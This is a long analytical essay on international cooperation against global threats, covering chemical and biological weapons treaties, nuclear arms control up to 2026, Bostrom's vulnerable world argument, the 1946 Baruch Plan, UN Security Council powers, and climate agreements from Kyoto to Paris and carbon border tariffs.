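Nuclear safeguards let some states keep nuclear weapons and stop the rest from getting them. The chemical and biological weapons conventions ban those weapons for every member, but only the chemical convention has an inspectorate.

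| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Year of signing | 1993 | 1972 |
| Inspectorate | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None |
| Members' reports | Declarations that inspectors check | Yearly reports that nobody checks |
| Destruction that inspectors verified | 72,304 tonnes | None |
| Best-known breach | Syria's attacks on its own people | The Soviet Union's secret programme |

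The European Leadership Network's *Commentary pack 2024* (2024) places the biological convention in the Cold War, when two superpowers dominated, and the chemical convention in the period of American dominance that followed. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so it was willing to sign a treaty without inspections.

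OPCW inspectors watched members destroy their declared stockpiles over 26 years. The United States finished last, in July 2023. The convention was not the only reason for this, because in 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. But inspection let rivals see that the other side was destroying its weapons too, which made it easier to continue through years of delays and rising costs.

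Inspectors can verify the destruction of only those weapons that governments declare. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused might demand an inspection in return.

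Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and materials, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But investigators from the OPCW and the UN found that Syrian government forces later dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so Syria could keep it legally. The sarin suggests that Syria had hidden part of its old programme.

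The inspectorate detected these breaches fairly well, but the response was weak. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in 2017. The other members then gave the OPCW, where no country has a veto, the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States also struck Syrian bases twice, the second time with Britain and France. Syria's new government began to cooperate with inspectors after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still urging other countries to help Syria destroy its leftover weapons.

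Removing most of Syria's stockpile was still very valuable. Syria's later attacks were mostly small compared with what 1,300 tonnes would have allowed, and the armed groups that overran large parts of the country might otherwise have seized much of that material.

The biological convention had a far worse breach. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding it in a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and other members had no right to send inspectors. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme existed in 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the United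 States was cheating too.

An inspectorate might not have stopped this. The same fermenter can grow anthrax or make vaccine, and workers can clean it before an inspector arrives. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Chemical weapons are also related to civilian products, but an army needs tonnes of agent, and a stockpile of filled shells has no peaceful use. A biological programme can keep a few vials of seed culture and grow the rest when it needs it.

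Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it objected that inspections could reveal too much, including the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories, and still not catch enough cheats. Even weak inspections might have made it harder to run a programme as large as the Soviet one, which needed many sites and thousands of staff. They would do less against a small laboratory, which may be enough to make a pathogen that spreads around the world.

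### The nuclear treaties in 2026

NPT members normally try to agree on a final document by consensus at their review conferences. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. The draft included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American delegates insisted on keeping them. Iran rejected them and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites.

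In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that NPT review conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them.

The conference's president called a third failure to agree on a document "disastrous for this regime". The immediate damage is smaller than that implies, because members' obligations and inspections continue without one, and delegates still expressed general support for the treaty. In Krasner's terms, most members still uphold the norm against spreading nuclear weapons. The promise to disarm is in more trouble, because the nuclear powers are improving their arsenals and some are expanding them.

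The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, nearly all of them American or Russian. Treaties contributed to the fall, but so did the end of the Cold War, and in 1991 both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The last agreement, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

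Russia had offered to keep to the limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, but President Trump declined. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the two governments were still not discussing the matter, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

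The American government wants the next agreement to include China. This is reasonable because China's arsenal is growing, but it makes a deal harder. China has several hundred warheads while the United States and Russia have thousands, so equal limits would either let China build many more or require the other two to cut much further. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but no limits, and formal negotiations have not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The association, which campaigns for arms control, wants all five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces in the meantime.

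The United States and Russia could partly monitor a freeze by satellite, as they did in the 1970s. They can count silos, bombers and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads on each missile. New START's inspectors could check those by choosing a missile and looking under its nose cone. Both countries have missiles that can carry more warheads than they do now, so without inspectors each has to plan for the most the other could load.

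## Giving an international body power over states

Inspectors can report that a state is building a banned weapon, but other states decide whether to act. Some writers argue that this won't be enough for the worst threats, and that the world will need an authority able to overrule governments. An entry on the EA Forum traces the argument to a 1945 speech that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

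### The vulnerable world argument

The best-known modern version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (both useful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If physicists had found instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, no government could have kept the method secret for long or collected all the glass. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed.

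The argument has three premises:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some invention will make mass destruction very cheap, or give governments strong reasons to cause it.
2. Some people or governments would then cause it.
3. Only very effective policing within states, and governance above them, could reliably stop them.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

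Policing individuals doesn't help when governments are the danger. If one nuclear power could destroy all of another's weapons in a surprise attack, each would be afraid to let the other strike first. If global warming were much faster, billions of people would each do a little harm, and every government would be tempted to leave emissions cuts to others. Bostrom argues that an authority above states is needed in both cases. Cheap weapons might also require one, because a single country that refused to police its laboratories could endanger everyone.

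Bostrom also argues against waiting until a threat is obvious. Both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A blogger could publish a recipe for a deadly pathogen tomorrow, leaving governments only hours or days to respond.

### Objections to the premises

Nobody has shown that the urn contains a black ball. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause destruction on that scale. Nuclear history partly supports this doubt, since only nine states have the bomb and no terrorist group is thought to have had one. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that inventors don't draw blindly, because new technologies develop from older ones and researchers could map the dangerous paths in advance and avoid them.

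Bostrom accepts part of this and recommends slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. That delays the problem but can't solve it if attack remains easier than defence. A map would help only if every country stayed away from the dangerous branches, and getting them to do so is the same problem of mutual restraint.

The claim that somebody would use such a weapon seems more likely to be true. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even if they were certain to be caught. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss at least eight. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but it might not survive eight releases of an unstoppable pathogen.

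The best reply is that wanting to kill millions doesn't make a group able to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed to kill anyone with them. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed only about a dozen people. But the cult failed because the work was hard, so this reply is reassuring only as long as such weapons remain hard to make and use.

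Reducing the number of would-be attackers would help less than one might expect. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed to cause devastation is between one and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 are needed, which has a probability of log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5%. Bostrom gives a similar range of 5% to 10%.

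The weakest premise is that only a world authority could prevent disaster. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists, because the authority can forbid the dangerous act. This is nearly true by definition, since an authority that couldn't stop the act wouldn't count as effective. It doesn't show that anyone could build such an authority. Narrower measures also exist, as Bostrom acknowledges. For example, governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely watched companies instead of letting anyone buy a synthesizer. Bostrom correctly replies that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers, but this supports a general world government only if the remaining dangers are likely enough to justify the risks of having one.

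### An authority nobody can remove

Those risks include tyranny. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond to alarms. A government could use the same system to find its critics. Bostrom calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

National tyrannies sometimes end because they lose a war, fall behind their rivals or face pressure from abroad. A world tyranny would have no rivals, and Bostrom warns that it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. An international authority might, for example, halve a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe but also carry some chance each year of being captured by a permanent tyranny.

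| | Chance of avoiding both disasters for a century |
|---|---|
| No authority | 90% |
| Authority with a 0.02% yearly chance of capture | 93% |
| Authority with a 0.1% yearly chance of capture | 86% |

If the two disasters are equally bad, the authority is worth having only if its yearly chance of being captured is below 0.05%, the amount of risk it removes. Nobody can estimate either number nearly that precisely.

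Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. Governments could also build it while the world is calm, which might keep frightened leaders from building a cruder one in a crisis. Ćirković doubts that surveillance would reduce the original danger, because oppression creates people who want revenge. His main evidence is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to conquer the Earth after Red Guards murder her father. A novel can't show how common such people are, but the mechanism is plausible and would make the authority's job harder.

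### International ownership of the atom

Governments have seriously discussed an authority of this kind once, after the Second World War. In January 1946 the UN set up a commission on atomic energy, and the US State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson to decide what the US should propose. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They published their plan in March.

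Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, set out to design an inspection system and concluded that inspection alone would fail. Making power station fuel involves mostly the same steps as making bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. One large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question its workers and keep track of scientists. Good engineers wouldn't want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own couldn't recognise a factory that used a new method.

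The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous parts of the industry. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and some power stations under licence.

Ownership by the authority would make cheating much easier to detect. When countries may mine uranium for power stations, inspectors have to find out where every tonne goes, but if only the authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends.

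The authority would have had extensive power over an industry but almost no military force, so it would have depended on other states for enforcement against a determined great power. Barnard and colleagues proposed spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs. They also expected a seizure to give other countries a clear warning and time to respond.

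The consultants assumed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this isn't possible, so more of the industry would have had to stay under international control.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and added punishments. In the speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to deliberately obstructing the authority, and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which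 left little time for debate. His plan therefore barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for these offences.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward a very different treaty.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | An international authority | An international authority, with private companies in mining and refining | National governments, under a ban on atomic weapons |
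| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls and punishments are in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The UN, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Removed for atomic offences | Kept |

The order of steps was at least as contentious as the veto. Barnard and colleagues wanted the authority to survey and control raw materials first, then take over production plants, and deal with explosives last. American plants and bombs would meanwhile stay on American soil, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. Baruch kept this order, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits at the start in return for a promise that the United States would give up its bombs later.

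Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the American proposal to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research. The United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet proposal was equally one-sided, since it required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had shown that inspection worked. Negotiators can often solve this kind of problem by having both sides give up a little at a time. But a country that has revealed where its uranium is can't take the information back if the deal fails.

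Soviet policy shifted slightly in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the two sides still disagreed over the veto and over who would disarm first. At the end of December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so the vote changed nothing. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

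### Why the plan failed

Some critics blamed Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe say he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and persuaded the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard to compromise later. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the council. A summary of the proposed treaty in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* supports their view, stating that a grave violation might give other countries the right to self-defence.

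Others blame the plan's unequal terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Perhaps no terms would have worked. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and expected Truman to keep his bombs too. American leaders also had doubts, because they were bringing their troops home from Europe and wanted the bomb to deter the Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

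This last explanation is the most convincing. Gromyko's recollection forty years later is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. Better terms would have removed some Soviet objections but not the main one, that a closed and much weaker state would have had to let foreigners survey its territory. Coe and Vaynman's argument about military secrets applies fully here. The failure therefore shows how hard it is to found such an authority between rivals, but not how well one would work.

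### What the Security Council can order

The UN Security Council holds the strongest power that states have given to a world body. Under the UN Charter, the council can decide that a situation threatens peace and then order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise members to use force. A decision needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. States must obey the council's orders even if they voted against them or had no vote.

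The council has sometimes used this power almost like a legislature. In 2004 it ordered every state, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order addressed Bostrom's worry about the danger from small groups. But the committee overseeing the order mostly reads governments' reports and offers help, and it can't search a laboratory or punish a country that does nothing.

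The council also has no army. The UN's founders expected members to place troops at its disposal, but the members never did. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the council authorised force and an American-led coalition supplied it.

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions or the use of force. The council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran when the five agreed, but could do little about Syria when Russia objected. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only when the council is voting to recommend a peaceful settlement. The General Assembly condemned the invasion a few days later, but it can't order states to act.

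Abolishing the veto would help when a great power is protecting a smaller ally. It would help much less against the great power itself, because a majority that voted to punish Russia would still have to decide whether to fight a nuclear-armed state. The veto also gives the great powers a reason to stay in the UN. The Security Council therefore has the most authority over weak states and the least over the few that could start a nuclear war, while Bostrom's argument requires authority over both.

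### One strong centre or many smaller ones

The historian Michael Bess thinks states can build stronger world institutions if they do so gradually. *A Promising Track Record* (2022), a chapter of his book *Planet in Peril*, describes how quickly international bodies have multiplied since 1900. It presents the OECD, the UN, NATO and the European Union as increasingly deep forms of integration. Later chapters propose learning from the EU, strengthening the UN by 2100 and completing a system of global governance in the following century.

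The EU is the best evidence for this view, since its members accept laws they voted against and a court that can overrule them. But they joined voluntarily, share a region and can leave, as Britain did. Growth in the number of institutions is also weak evidence that they work. And if Bostrom is right that a dangerous invention might give only days of warning, a plan for 2100 could be far too slow.

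The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, favoured polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions. She had studied farmers and fishers who managed shared water and fish stocks without a central authority, often by making their own rules and watching one another. She later argued that cities, regions and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, because they can try different policies and copy those that succeed. She acknowledged that some places would free ride and that polluters might move to them.

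Whether one world regulator is better than several independent ones depends on how much damage a single failure does. Suppose each regulator has a 95% chance of choosing a rule that works. A single world regulator then has a 5% chance of failing everywhere at once. With ten independent regulators, the chance that all succeed is only about 60%, but it is almost impossible for all of them to fail. Ten regulators are better for air pollution, because those that fail can copy those that succeed. A single regulator is much safer for a pathogen that could escape from any one country.

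The consultants of 1946 tried to combine the two approaches. They wanted to centralise only dangerous work, and warned against giving the authority anything that countries could safely do themselves. But they expected new discoveries to change which work was dangerous, and left open whether the authority, the Security Council or individual countries would have the final say on this. An authority that could decide alone could extend its own powers, but requiring every country to agree would let any one of them block a change that the others urgently needed.

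## Costs that many countries must share: climate change

No world authority can order a country to burn less coal, so governments have tried to limit climate change by agreement since 1992. This is much harder than protecting the ozone layer. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, but carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and boilers in every country, and replacing all of these costs far more than replacing CFCs did.

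Cutting emissions is an aggregate effort, in which each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calculates how much a purely self-interested government would do. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of that. It will therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid a tonne, although the world gains from any cut that costs less than $25. With ten equal countries, the carbon price would be 10% of the ideal, and with countries of their actual sizes, the average is about 12%.

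The incentive to cut emissions is even weaker because people pay for cuts now, while most of the benefit goes to people who will be alive decades later. At a discount rate of 3%, preventing $100 of damage in 50 years is worth only about $23 today. Nobody knows how much warming would make an ice sheet collapse, so each government can tell itself that its own emissions won't cause the collapse.

### What the science panel can settle

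Governments at least share a source of facts. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Every five to seven years, hundreds of unpaid scientists review the published research, and governments approve the summary line by line. This is slow and encourages cautious wording, but a government can't easily dispute a finding it has approved.

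In 1990 the panel could not say whether people had caused the warming seen so far. By 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". It also halved the range for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5–4°C. This progress doesn't show where the tipping points are, and in Barrett's theory even a large reduction in uncertainty may not change governments' incentives.

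The ozone treaty's members can vote to tighten limits after their scientists report. Members of the climate convention decide by consensus, so a few countries can stop the rest from acting on an IPCC report. The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, failed to agree on a final pact amid disputes over fossil fuels and climate science itself, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026).

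### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for 37 industrial countries and the European Community, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions over 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified it.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, so emitting 10 million tonnes too much meant making up 13 million. But governments still had to negotiate the next period's limits, so a country that had exceeded its limit could ask for a looser one or simply leave. Canada, which was far over its limit, gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty. When Nordhaus simulated a club of Kyoto's original members with no penalties, the club collapsed in every run,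 and each country ended up doing only what was in its own interest.

All 36 countries that still had targets at the end of the first period met them, counting the permits and credits they bought. As Russia's case showed, meeting a target is weak evidence that the treaty changed anything.

Economists' estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's effect differ. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto targets lowered countries' domestic emissions by about 7%. To correct for selection bias, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a sign of a general willingness to join treaties. This choice is debatable because the court's members may also differ from other countries in their energy policies.

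Other researchers have compared each country that had a Kyoto target with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of countries without targets. If a country's emissions before Kyoto moved like a mix of 60% of one such country and 40% of another, the same mix's later emissions suggest what would have happened without a target. *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, by Almer and Winkler, used this method and found very little evidence that targets reduced the major emitters' carbon dioxide emissions. Nada Maamoun used the same method and found an average cut of about 7% in greenhouse gases. In Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun argues that the world would have been worse off without the protocol, though its targets were too weak.

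These results may conflict less than they seem to. A single country's emissions can drift 7% from its stand-in's for other reasons, so an effect of that size is easy to miss in one country and easier to see in an average over many. But an average can mislead if production moves abroad. If a factory that emits 5 units moves from a country with a target to one without, the gap between the two countries' emissions widens by 10 units, although world emissions haven't changed. Aichele and Felbermayr found signs of such a shift. In countries with targets, a larger share of the carbon emitted to make what they consumed came from abroad, and their total carbon footprint did not fall.

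Even a real 7% cut would have been small globally. The countries with targets, excluding the United States, produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide in 2010, so the cut was less than 2% of the world total. World greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), so on the most favourable estimates Kyoto offset about one year's growth.

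### Paris and the pledges countries set themselves

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country is expected to take part, but each decides how much to do. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their pledges. Experts review the reports, other governments can ask questions, and members take stock of collective progress every five years. Nearly every country joined, although the United States has since left.

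Each year, UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100. The figures below for the first two years come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). For 2026, the pledge figure comes from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) and the policy figure from Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary.

| Year of report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
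|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Some of the yearly change in projected warming is not real progress. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 to changes in its methods, and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. The longer trend is clearer, with projected warming under current policies down by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*.

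Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP gives the agreement a key role in this. But UNEP's evidence also points to other causes. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and much of that growth began before Paris. Germany started guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and the price of solar panels fell by roughly two-thirds between 2010 and 2015. Countries would have bought cheap panels without a treaty. China also had a separate reason to burn less coal, because of its air pollution.

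The agreement probably had some effect. Many governments adopted net-zero emissions targets after 2015, and deadlines for new pledges force ministries to produce plans. But there is no good estimate of how large that effect was. The Oslo-Potsdam formula can at least show how much the agreement's score depends on the guess. The table uses 2.8°C of warming as the actual result and 1.5°C as the best possible one, though 1.5°C is a political goal that nobody has shown to be economically ideal.

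| Guess at projected warming without Paris | Reduction due to Paris | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8°C | 1.0°C | 0.43 |
| 3.3°C | 0.5°C | 0.28 |
| 3.0°C | 0.2°C | 0.13 |
| 2.8°C | 0 | 0 |

The score in the top row is too high, because it counts every solar panel and national law since 2015 as a result of the treaty, and the one in the bottom row is probably too low. Even a score in the middle would leave most of the problem unsolved. Greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, including land use. To return to 1.5°C by 2100 after overshooting it, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's account of the UNEP report. Current pledges, if kept, would cut them by 11–15%.

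### Testing pledge and review

The Paris Agreement relies on the hope that governments will promise and do more when others are watching. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this on 195 students in groups of five.

Each student had five chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each student. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every student lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the chance of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips. Contributing a €1 chip beyond the first 50 was therefore worth €0.45 to the student who gave it up (€0.40 from the lower risk and €0.05 directly) but €2.25 to the group, so the students faced a prisoner's dilemma.

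The students proposed a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. Some groups had no review. In the others, students graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end.

Groups with a review pledged more, and in two of the three versions of the review they also set clearly higher targets. Contributions hardly changed in the groups that graded pledges or gave grades between stages. They were 19% higher in the groups that expected grades at the end, but this difference could easily have been chance (P = 0.112). Those groups still faced an average 62% risk of the loss, compared with 84% for groups with no review.

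Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62% would be valuable if the effect were real, and an experiment with about ten groups per version could easily miss an effect of that size. More discouragingly, free riding in the first stage separated the groups that failed from those that succeeded. In the 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips, almost nobody had given five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer had 1.7 such free riders on average, and the other members cut back too once they saw them, a pattern that bad grades didn't change.

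Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries should keep the review but add something stronger. Other designs might do better. In a 2021 experiment based on a model by the economist Bård Harstad, pledge and review made groups more efficient because it let cooperative players test each other without risk.

Real governments also find it harder than students to judge one another, because their pledges take different forms. Some pledge to cut total emissions, others to cut emissions per unit of output or compared with a forecast. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments in Antalya again failed to agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, and the item passes automatically to the next conference.

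### A club with tariffs

Nordhaus proposes a climate club that would make it costly for countries to stay out. Each member would keep a minimum price on carbon, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to get countries to join, much as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did, rather than to match the carbon in each product.

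In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join.

| | Yearly result if the US joins | Yearly result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4% tariff | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

Most of the gain from joining comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, so that part would disappear if every country joined. But a country that then left would face tariffs from every other country.

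Nordhaus ran a model of 15 regions with 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined the club. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2–3% brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because the cost of cutting emissions had risen steeply while the cost of the tariff hadn't. In the model, a $50 price reduces emissions by 36% if all regions take part, and a $100 price reduces them by 72%. The club therefore works best for cuts smaller than the 45% that UNEP says the world needs by 2035, which is a serious limit.

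The results also depend on the assumption that outsiders won't retaliate, since the treaty would change trade law to forbid retaliation. Nordhaus warns that the danger to open trade is so great that governments should accept it only if the climate benefits are clear.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models a climate club in which outsiders can retaliate with tariffs of their own. The club still cuts emissions, but the size of the cut depends on its founders. If the European Union and the United States founded it, every country would join at a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, and emissions would fall by 18.6%. Adding China as a founder would raise the maximum price to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two-thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve. With the EU as the only founder, the club could achieve about one-third of the ideal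 tax's cut.

In both models, the threat of tariffs can bring in every country if the carbon price is modest, so members never have to impose them. Real governments may be less predictable. They can retaliate by withholding minerals or military help as well as by raising tariffs, and some might accept a loss to avoid giving in. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that linking trade to climate creates at best a coordination problem, in which countries could end up cooperating on both or on neither. In their experiments, the link sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The obvious founding members also disagree more than the models allow, since the United States now opposes carbon pricing even for ships.

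### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the closest existing policy to a club tariff. It makes importers of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser pay for the carbon emitted in making them, roughly as European producers already do. Importers can deduct any carbon price paid in the country of origin.

Such a charge does little to cut emissions directly. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that even ideal carbon border taxes would deliver only 3.4% of the cut that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would. Border taxes don't cover anything that countries don't trade, and if they are based on national average emissions, a single factory gains nothing by becoming cleaner. They also lower the price of fossil fuels, which encourages other countries to burn more.

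The deduction may matter more, because a government that prices carbon at home can keep money that would otherwise go to Brussels. According to Prokerala's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026), India is asking the EU to recognise its carbon trading scheme, which is the kind of response supporters hoped for.

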